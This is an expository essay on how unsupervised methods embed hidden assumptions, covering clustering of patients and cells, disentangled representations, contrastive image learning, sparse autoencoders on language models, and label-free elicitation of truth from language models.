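Stability measures how much the result changes between samples, and a biased method can give nearly the same wrong result every time. Suppose a measurement is Gaussian in a single population, and two laboratories each use k-means to divide their own patients into two groups. Both will place the boundary near the mean. The two boundaries classify about 7% of the population differently if each laboratory has 100 patients, but only about 0.7% if each has 10,000. More data therefore make the false division look more reliable, and replication in a second cohort doesn't reveal the error.

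Yousef and colleagues found a similar problem in real cells. They divided retinal rods into three clusters, then resampled the cells and measured how much each cluster overlapped with its closest match. The least stable rod cluster had an average overlap of 0.84, compared with 0.39 for the least stable of 16 clusters of bipolar cells, another retinal cell type. The rod clusters therefore look more trustworthy by this measure, even though rods have no established subtypes and bipolar cells have about 15. Retraining the neural network reversed the order, with an average adjusted Rand index of 0.95 between the bipolar partitions and 0.74 between the rod partitions.

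Retraining can't detect a bias that all the networks share. With a different type of network, four of five training runs divided the rods the same way. The median cell in the smaller cluster had 2,691 counted RNA molecules, compared with 1,004 in the larger one, so the split may mostly reflect how thoroughly the experiment measured each cell. When Yousef and colleagues gave the network this count and another technical measure as inputs, the split disappeared.

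Chang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Machine Learning for Scientific Discovery*, recommend repeating an analysis with different preprocessing, methods and settings, and setting aside some data at the start for validation. A finding that survives these changes doesn't depend on any one choice, but it can still depend on an assumption that all the versions share, such as that the data have groups.

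Instability is therefore a reason to doubt a partition, but stability alone is not enough to support one. In *Immunoproteomic insights into inflammatory diseases of the critically endangered black rhinoceros* (2026), consensus clustering of 80 blood samples by their proteins produced two stable groups, of 44 and 36. The groups were not significantly related to subspecies, sex, age class or reported health. They could reflect something that nobody recorded, or they could be the kind of stable division that the method finds in data without groups.

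### Five groups of adult diabetes

In 2018, Emma Ahlqvist and colleagues proposed replacing the two main types of adult diabetes with five groups. They used six variables from 8,980 newly diagnosed patients in southern Sweden: age at diagnosis, body mass index, average blood sugar over recent months, estimates of insulin production and insulin resistance, and the presence of antibodies typical of autoimmune diabetes. Patients with the antibodies formed one group. For the rest, the researchers standardised the other five variables and ran k-means with four groups, separately for men and women. They named these four groups severe insulin-deficient, severe insulin-resistant, mild obesity-related and mild age-related diabetes.

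Similar groups appeared in three other cohorts from Sweden and Finland, so the result wasn't peculiar to one set of patients. But if patients vary continuously in much the same way in every cohort, k-means with the same variables and $k$ would also produce similar groups each time.

The patients' later health provides better evidence, because the clustering didn't use it. The insulin-resistant group had a higher risk of kidney disease than the two mild groups, and eye damage was more common in the insulin-deficient group. Whether a doctor should use the groups depends on how well they predict these outcomes compared with the measurements alone.

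John Dennis and colleagues tested the groups in 2019 with data from two large drug trials. They found the same groups, but simple measures predicted outcomes as well or better. Age at diagnosis predicted how quickly blood sugar control worsened about as well as the groups did. Kidney function at the start of the trial predicted kidney disease better than the groups did. A combination of sex, age at diagnosis, body mass index and blood sugar also better predicted how patients would respond to different drugs.

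One reason is that grouping discards information. If a risk rises steadily with a Gaussian measurement, dividing patients at the average keeps only 64% of the variation in risk that the measurement explains. A patient just above the average gets the same prediction as one far above it, although the first is much more like a patient just below the average. Using more groups reduces this loss but doesn't eliminate it.

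The comparison for kidney disease is less direct, because kidney function wasn't one of the variables used to form the groups. The result shows that doctors already had a better predictor, but not that the same variables would have predicted better without grouping. The five groups may still be a convenient summary or help researchers look for different causes. For choosing a treatment, the results of Dennis and colleagues favour using the measurements directly.

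### Four classes of autism

In *Decomposition of phenotypic heterogeneity in autism reveals underlying genetic programs*, Litman, Sauerwald and colleagues (2025) fitted a mixture model to 239 features of 5,392 autistic children, mostly answers to questionnaires about behaviour and development. The model handles yes-or-no answers, categories and numerical scores, and takes age and sex into account.

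They compared models with different numbers of classes on several measures of fit, and no single measure settled the question. They chose four partly because clinicians found that solution the easiest to interpret:

| Class | Share of children | Main features |
|---|---|---|
| Social/behavioral | 37% | More social difficulties, repetitive behaviour, anxiety and attention problems, but no developmental delays |
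| Moderate challenges | 34% | Fewer difficulties than other autistic children in every category |
| Mixed ASD with DD | 19% | Developmental delays, with a mixed pattern of other difficulties |
| Broadly affected | 10% | More difficulties in every category |

(ASD stands for autism spectrum disorder and DD for developmental delay.)

The moderate and broadly affected classes, which include 44% of the children, lie at opposite ends of every category, so they could be two ends of a continuous range of severity. Mixture models of this kind usually assume that answers are unrelated within each class. If severity varies continuously and affects many answers at once, the model needs several classes to represent it. The other two classes are harder to explain by severity alone because they have different kinds of difficulty.

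The classes changed little when Litman and colleagues refitted the model from different starting points or with random halves of the children. They then fitted a model to 108 features that were also available for 861 children in another cohort, whom trained clinicians had assessed. The pattern of high and low scores across the classes correlated at 0.93 between the two cohorts. This makes it unlikely that the classes came from errors in the parents' reports, but they could replicate just as well if they were a stable division of a continuous range.

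A more basic bias can come from how researchers recruit participants. *Categories or dimensions?* (2026) reviews studies of whether autism, attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and language disorders are distinct categories or ends of a continuous range. Combining people recruited from clinics with people recruited from the general population may leave too few with intermediate scores, which can make a continuous trait look like two groups. Of the six studies in the review that used clustering, four had this risk. It is less of a concern for the four autism classes, because all the children in the model had a diagnosis.

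The genetic evidence is the most informative, since Litman and colleagues didn't use genetic data to form the classes. New mutations likely to damage a gene were 1.66 times as common in the broadly affected class as in the children's non-autistic siblings, but only 1.17 times as common in the social/behavioral class. Only the class with mixed features and developmental delays had significantly more rare damaging inherited variants than the siblings. In that class, the new mutations mostly affected genes that are active before or soon after birth. In the social/behavioral class, whose members had few early delays and were diagnosed later, the new mutations affected genes that become more active after birth.

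These results are evidence that the classes are related to biological differences between the children. Some comparisons involve small groups, such as the 145 broadly affected children with the necessary genetic data, so they need replication too. The results don't show that autism has four distinct forms. If damaging mutations become steadily more common as developmental delays become more severe, any division that groups the most delayed children together will show a genetic difference.

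To help distinguish these possibilities, researchers could make a comparison like the one by Dennis and colleagues, testing whether a child's class predicts genetic variants in a new cohort better than the child's scores for severity, developmental delay and other difficulties do. If the class adds nothing to those scores, the genetic differences are no reason to prefer four classes to a continuous description.

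## Neural networks trained without labels

Networks such as TabClustPFN learn to cluster by training on artificial data sets whose groups are known. Many other networks train on data without labels and return features instead of groups. A feature is a number that measures some property, such as the brightness of an object in a picture. Many different sets of features can describe the same data equally well, so these networks depend on built-in assumptions as much as clustering methods do.

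### Separating the causes of variation

Suppose every picture in a collection shows one disc, and the discs vary only in size and brightness. Disentanglement means trying to recover such causes from the pictures alone, so that one number in the network's output changes with size and another with brightness.

Write $s$ for size and $b$ for brightness, both in standard deviations from the average, and suppose they are independent Gaussians. Now rotate the axes by 45 degrees:

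$$u = \frac{s+b}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad v = \frac{b-s}{\sqrt{2}}$$

The probability of a disc depends only on $s^2+b^2$, which equals $u^2+v^2$, so $u$ and $v$ are independent Gaussians too. A program could draw $u$ and $v$, convert them to a size and a brightness, and produce the same pictures with the same frequencies. Raising $u$ alone makes a disc larger and brighter, and raising $v$ alone makes it smaller and brighter. Rotating $s$ and $b$ by any other angle gives another possible pair of causes. As with the jar and its contents, the network therefore cannot identify the true pair, however many pictures it is trained on.

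The same problem arises with non-Gaussian causes. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that any two or more independent causes with a probability density have infinitely many such alternatives. In each alternative, changing one new cause changes all the old ones, yet the distribution of the data stays the same. One way to construct an alternative is to convert each cause to a Gaussian with the same percentiles, rotate, and convert back. With a 45-degree rotation, a disc at the 84th percentile for size and the 50th for brightness can have new causes at the 76th and 24th percentiles.

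The theorem covers arbitrary data, so a method could still work if its biases suited the pictures people use. Locatello and colleagues tested this by training more than 12,000 networks on seven collections of simple images with known causes. Each network compressed an image into ten numbers and rebuilt the image from them. The study compared six methods, each with six strengths of its main penalty and 50 random starting points. All six methods are designed to make the ten numbers independent of one another. Independence can't help in the disc example, because $u$ and $v$ are as independent as $s$ and $b$.

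The choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in how well the networks separated the causes. Adding penalty strength raised this to 59%, and the random starting point accounted for the rest. A network with a poor penalty strength often beat one with a good penalty strength because it had a better starting point. No score computed without labels reliably identified the good networks. Settings that did well on one data set did at least as well as random settings on another in only 59% of trials, where chance would give about 50% if there were no ties.

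These results apply to six methods and toy-like images, and Locatello and colleagues tried only a fixed range of settings. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) repeats that the right inductive biases may be enough in practice. But a user without labels could not have known which of the 12,000 networks had them.

Extra information can remove the ambiguity. Pierre Comon showed in 1994 that if the causes are not Gaussian and the data are a linear mixture of them, the causes are identifiable, apart from their order and scale. For data that aren't linear mixtures, Locatello and colleagues suggest using time, groups of related images, or a learner that can act on what it sees. If only the brightness of the disc changes between two pictures, the correct description changes in one number, while the rotated one changes in both $u$ and $v$. Anyone who knows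 that only one cause changed can therefore reject the rotated description. Locatello and other researchers proved in 2020 that, under certain conditions, such pairs are enough even if the learner is given only the number of causes that changed, not which ones. The pairs have no labels such as "large" or "bright", but someone has to know or assume that most causes stayed the same within each pair.

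### Which changes an image model should ignore

In contrastive learning on images, a program often makes two altered copies of each picture, for example by cropping it, flipping it or shifting its colours. Training then teaches the network to give the two copies similar features and different pictures dissimilar ones. The network learns to ignore whatever the alterations change, so whoever chooses the alterations decides which pictures it treats as the same.

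In the earlier example of red and blue running shoes and football boots, if the alterations include strong colour changes, training encourages the network to treat a red running shoe and a blue one as the same. This makes it easier to group the items by sport and harder to group them by colour. Lao (2026), in *Position*, gives the example of flipping pictures from left to right, which is harmless for recognising most objects but can reverse the meaning of a road sign.

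The alterations also depend on what the pictures show. Two random crops of a photograph centred on a dog will usually both show the dog, but two crops of a street may show a bus and a tree, and training would still push their features together. Lao reports that DINO, a widely used family of image models, improved with more training data when the pictures were centred on objects, but did worse after training on more generic pictures. The test used ImageNet, whose photographs are mostly centred on one object. The drop therefore shows that the training pictures have to suit the test, but not that generic pictures give worse features for every purpose.

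Human choices influence even unlabelled data. Photographers choose what to put in the centre, and the makers of a data set choose which photographs to keep. An image search for "tiger" returns mostly standard poses, and one for "cup" returns many cups with the handle on the right. A model trained on such pictures can learn these photographic habits as if they were facts about tigers and cups.

Later systems can inherit the same biases from the models they build on. Lao examined all 287 papers with "unsupervised" in the title at CVPR, a leading computer vision conference, from 2020 to 2025. A growing share relied on a model that someone else had already trained, and much of the time that model came from one of a few families, including DINO and CLIP. CLIP was trained on images paired with text written by people, so a method that uses it without labels still benefits from a great deal of human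 description.

The count shows how often researchers used pretrained models, but not how much of each result came from them. To find out, Lao recommends running the same method on several models pretrained in different ways. If the method finds objects with only one of them, the ability to find objects probably came from that model.

Lao argues that researchers should state their assumptions because assumptions are unavoidable and often useful. Lao is replying to the objection that all learning involves human choices, so the distinction between supervised and unsupervised learning is mostly semantic. Unsupervised methods can still differ greatly in how much they assume. Some assumptions come from physics rather than human taste, such as the assumption that parts of a picture that move together belong to one object.

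### Features inside language models

Researchers also use unlabelled learning to study existing networks. A language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, its activations. A sparse autoencoder approximates these as a sum of features, each a direction in the space of activations. Its training rewards accurate reconstruction with few features active at a time. Researchers then look for a meaning in each feature, such as "text in Hebrew", and some have hoped to list every concept a model uses.

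Two autoencoders trained on the same activations can learn different features, which is evidence against there being one correct list. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the random starting values and counted a feature as shared if its directions in the two autoencoders were within about 46 degrees of each other. For autoencoders with 131,000 features trained on activations from Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared. Larger autoencoders shared a smaller proportion. Many features that appeared in only one run still had clear meanings, so a feature can be meaningful without belonging to a single correct list.

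Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on the older model GPT-2 and measured how often each feature reappeared. They also compared types of autoencoder that enforce sparsity in different ways. The ReLU type pays a penalty for active features, JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature, and TopK keeps a fixed number of the most active features. These are their results at similar levels of sparsity:

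| Type | Variation in activations explained | Features in at least 95% of other runs | Features in at most 5% of other runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 88% | 62% | 3% |
| TopK | 89% | 52% | 10% |

The most stable type therefore gave the least accurate reconstruction. More training didn't remove the instability. For TopK, the share of features that almost never reappeared levelled off at about 8%, even after training on 10 billion pieces of text. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) likewise warns that autoencoders can behave well without finding reproducible features.

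Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features mattered much less than the stable ones for reconstruction and for predicting the next word. Together, the unstable features still occupied much the same part of the activation space in every run, but each run divided it along different directions. To show how this can happen, they built artificial data from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The other 80 reappeared in nearly every run, while the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. As with the discs, the data determined the plane but not the axes within it. They don't claim that this explains every unstable feature in real models.

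Curved concepts offer a related explanation. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) shows that language models arrange some concepts along smooth shapes, such as a loop for the days of the week. Moving the activations from "Wednesday" towards "Thursday" changed the model's output smoothly, which is evidence that the model uses the shape. An autoencoder can cover a loop with several overlapping features, each active on one stretch. Different runs can divide the loop in different places and reconstruct it equally well, so there may be no correct way to divide it.

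An autoencoder's architecture affects which concepts it can find. In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) derive a hidden assumption from each type of autoencoder, much as Peixoto and Kirkley do for community detection. A ReLU or JumpReLU feature is active on one side of a flat boundary, so a single feature can't isolate a concept surrounded by others, like the inner of two concentric rings. TopK can separate concepts that point in different directions, but it uses the same number of features for every input. It therefore assumes that all concepts have the same number of dimensions, whereas a day of the week needs two and a simpler concept may need one.

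When Hindupur and colleagues trained autoencoders on data that violated these assumptions, the autoencoders missed the corresponding concepts. SpaDE, a new type designed for such data, recovered concepts that the others missed. These experiments show that the architecture matters when the geometry of the concepts is known. Nobody knows the full geometry of the concepts in a large language model, so the experiments don't show which type is best for it.

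Reproducibility is useful evidence here, but a strongly biased method can reproduce a wrong result, as consensus clustering does on data without groups. To control for this, Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on an untrained GPT-2 with random parameters. Very few features were stable, so the method alone didn't produce the stability seen in the trained model. Automatically written descriptions of the features could still score well on the random model, so a convincing description is weaker evidence than it seems.

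### Searching for truth without labels

A language model can produce false text even when its activations contain the correct answer, for example because it imitates a common misconception. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to recover such answers without labels showing which were correct. They turned each question into two statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". A simple formula, called a probe, converted the activations for each statement into a number between 0 and 1, meant as the probability that the statement is true.

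Write $p^+$ for the number given to the "yes" statement and $p^-$ for the "no" statement. Training minimises the average of

$$\big[p^+ - (1-p^-)\big]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term is the consistency condition, which requires the two numbers to add up to 1. Giving both statements 0.5 would satisfy it, so the second term penalizes uncertainty. The penalty is 0.25 for the pair 0.5 and 0.5, but only 0.01 for 0.9 and 0.1.

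Across ten data sets and five models, the probe was right 71.2% of the time. The models' own answers were right 67.2% of the time, and a probe trained on correct labels was right 83.7% of the time. In one model, a prompt full of wrong answers cut the accuracy of the model's own answers from 80% to 71% but didn't reduce the probe's accuracy. The formula can't determine which of the two groups of statements is true, so Burns and colleagues reported whichever choice gave the higher accuracy. They also had to remove the average difference between statements ending in "yes" and statements ending in "no", because the probe might otherwise have found that difference.

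Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no feature of the questions satisfies the condition, although Burns and colleagues had expected few features other than truth to do so. For example, the feature "the question mentions cats" can be represented by $p^+ = 1$ and $p^- = 0$ for every question that mentions cats, and $p^+ = 0$ and $p^- = 1$ for every other question. The two numbers always add up to 1 and the smaller is 0, so this feature gets the lowest possible loss, zero, as would a perfect detector of truth.

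The theorem doesn't show that a simple probe can compute every such feature, or that training would find it. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that the result depends on inductive biases, which can come from the prompt, the model or the training procedure. They tested this by adding the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts containing film reviews. The probe's accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to chance, and in many runs it sorted the prompts perfectly by the added word. K-means and principal component analysis also separated the prompts by the word instead of the opinion. Both features were present in the activations, but the word made the larger difference and so determined the split, as the longer side of the rectangle does for k-means.

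In a more realistic version, the prompt gave the opinion of a character called Alice, and the methods predicted her opinion instead of the content of the review. This example is less clear because the prompt also said that everyone copies Alice's answers, which gives a model that follows the prompt a reason to predict her answer next. Still, someone using the methods to find the truth would have got the wrong feature.

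### The pretrained model as a prior

The consistency condition uses very little of what a language model has learned. A natural reply to Farquhar and colleagues is to use the model to determine which labels make sense together. Its training text contains many examples of people calling claims true, solutions wrong and answers helpful, so the model may already have a good prior for these concepts.

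Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, built a method on this idea. It searches for the set of labels with the highest score

$$U = \alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all other labelled examples}) - I$$

Here $y_i$ is the label of example $x_i$, $P$ is the pretrained model's probability, $I$ is the number of contradictions and $\alpha$ is a weight. The sum is high if the model can predict each label from the rest. The search starts with a few random labels, usually eight. It then adds or revises one label at a time, removes contradictions and usually keeps changes that raise the score.

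Suppose the examples are "honesty is more harmless than lying" and "writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests", together with the reverse of each. The logical conditions allow the first two to be labelled true and their reverses false, but they also allow the opposite labelling. The pretrained model selects the first labelling because it fits what the model has learned about harmlessness.

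Wen and colleagues used the labels to train Llama 3 models and tested them on new examples:

| Task | Accuracy with labels from the method | Accuracy with human or correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| Check solutions to maths problems | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) |
| Spot common misconceptions | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) |
| Predict the gender of a blog's author | 79.7% | 80.5% (correct labels) |
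| Choose the more helpful and harmless answer | 68.0% | 65.5% (human labels) |

On the gender task, people were right only about 60% of the time, so the method can be more accurate than the labels people would supply. On the misconceptions task, its results came closer to those with correct labels when the pretrained model was larger, as one would expect if the model supplies the prior. Wen and colleagues also trained a version of the assistant Claude 4 Sonnet with rewards based on the method's labels. On average, it matched a version trained with human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety but lower on maths and coding.

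*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical argument for this approach. The most coherent answers are those to which the pretrained model assigns the highest joint probability, so choosing them is a form of Occam's razor, with the model as the description language. The paper argues that the model is the best available prior because it has learned from the largest available sample of data. It also points out that the whole process, including pretraining, is semi-supervised. But a model that predicts human text well also learns common human mistakes, so the most coherent answers may be false.

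Wen and colleagues designed one task to make their method fail. The correct label for each pair of poems was the poem that mentioned the sun, but they asked the model only which poem was better. The method did no better than guessing, because the model's concept of a good poem gives no special weight to mentioning the sun. This illustrates the no free lunch argument, since only the researchers knew which labels were correct.

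Harder cases arise when the task is clear but another feature is more prominent. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested several methods on politically leaning statements that fact-checkers had rated for accuracy. When prompted to judge whether the statements were factually correct, nearly every method produced labels that matched political leaning better than factual accuracy. On maths problems, adding a character who agreed with one of the solutions lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points, while adding extra punctuation usually changed it by less than 5 points.

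They also tested how well methods could rank safe sequences of computer commands above malicious ones. When at least 99% of the training examples were safe, the best method trained on them had an AUC of at most 0.75. A probe trained on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger reached 0.87 with a large model, but only 0.67 with a small one. Labels from an easy task can therefore help with a very different one, though not reliably.

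Canavan and colleagues replaced the method of Wen and colleagues with one that needs less computation and repeatedly relabels the examples using the model's previous answers. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues had compared such methods with the original in *eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, and Canavan and colleagues report that the replacement produced labels of similar accuracy. The original method might still handle distracting features better, but it also gives a higher score to any concept that makes the labels easy to predict, including political leaning.

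The quality of a pretrained prior can also differ between groups of people. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) applied the method of Wen and colleagues to survey answers and the preferences of different groups. On a survey covering many countries, examples labelled by the method gave 71.7% accuracy on new questions, compared with 71.2% for examples with people's real answers. Compared with using no examples, accuracy rose substantially for Turkey and Jordan, didn't improve significantly for Nigeria or Russia, and fell for Brazil, which could be detected only with real answers from Brazilians.
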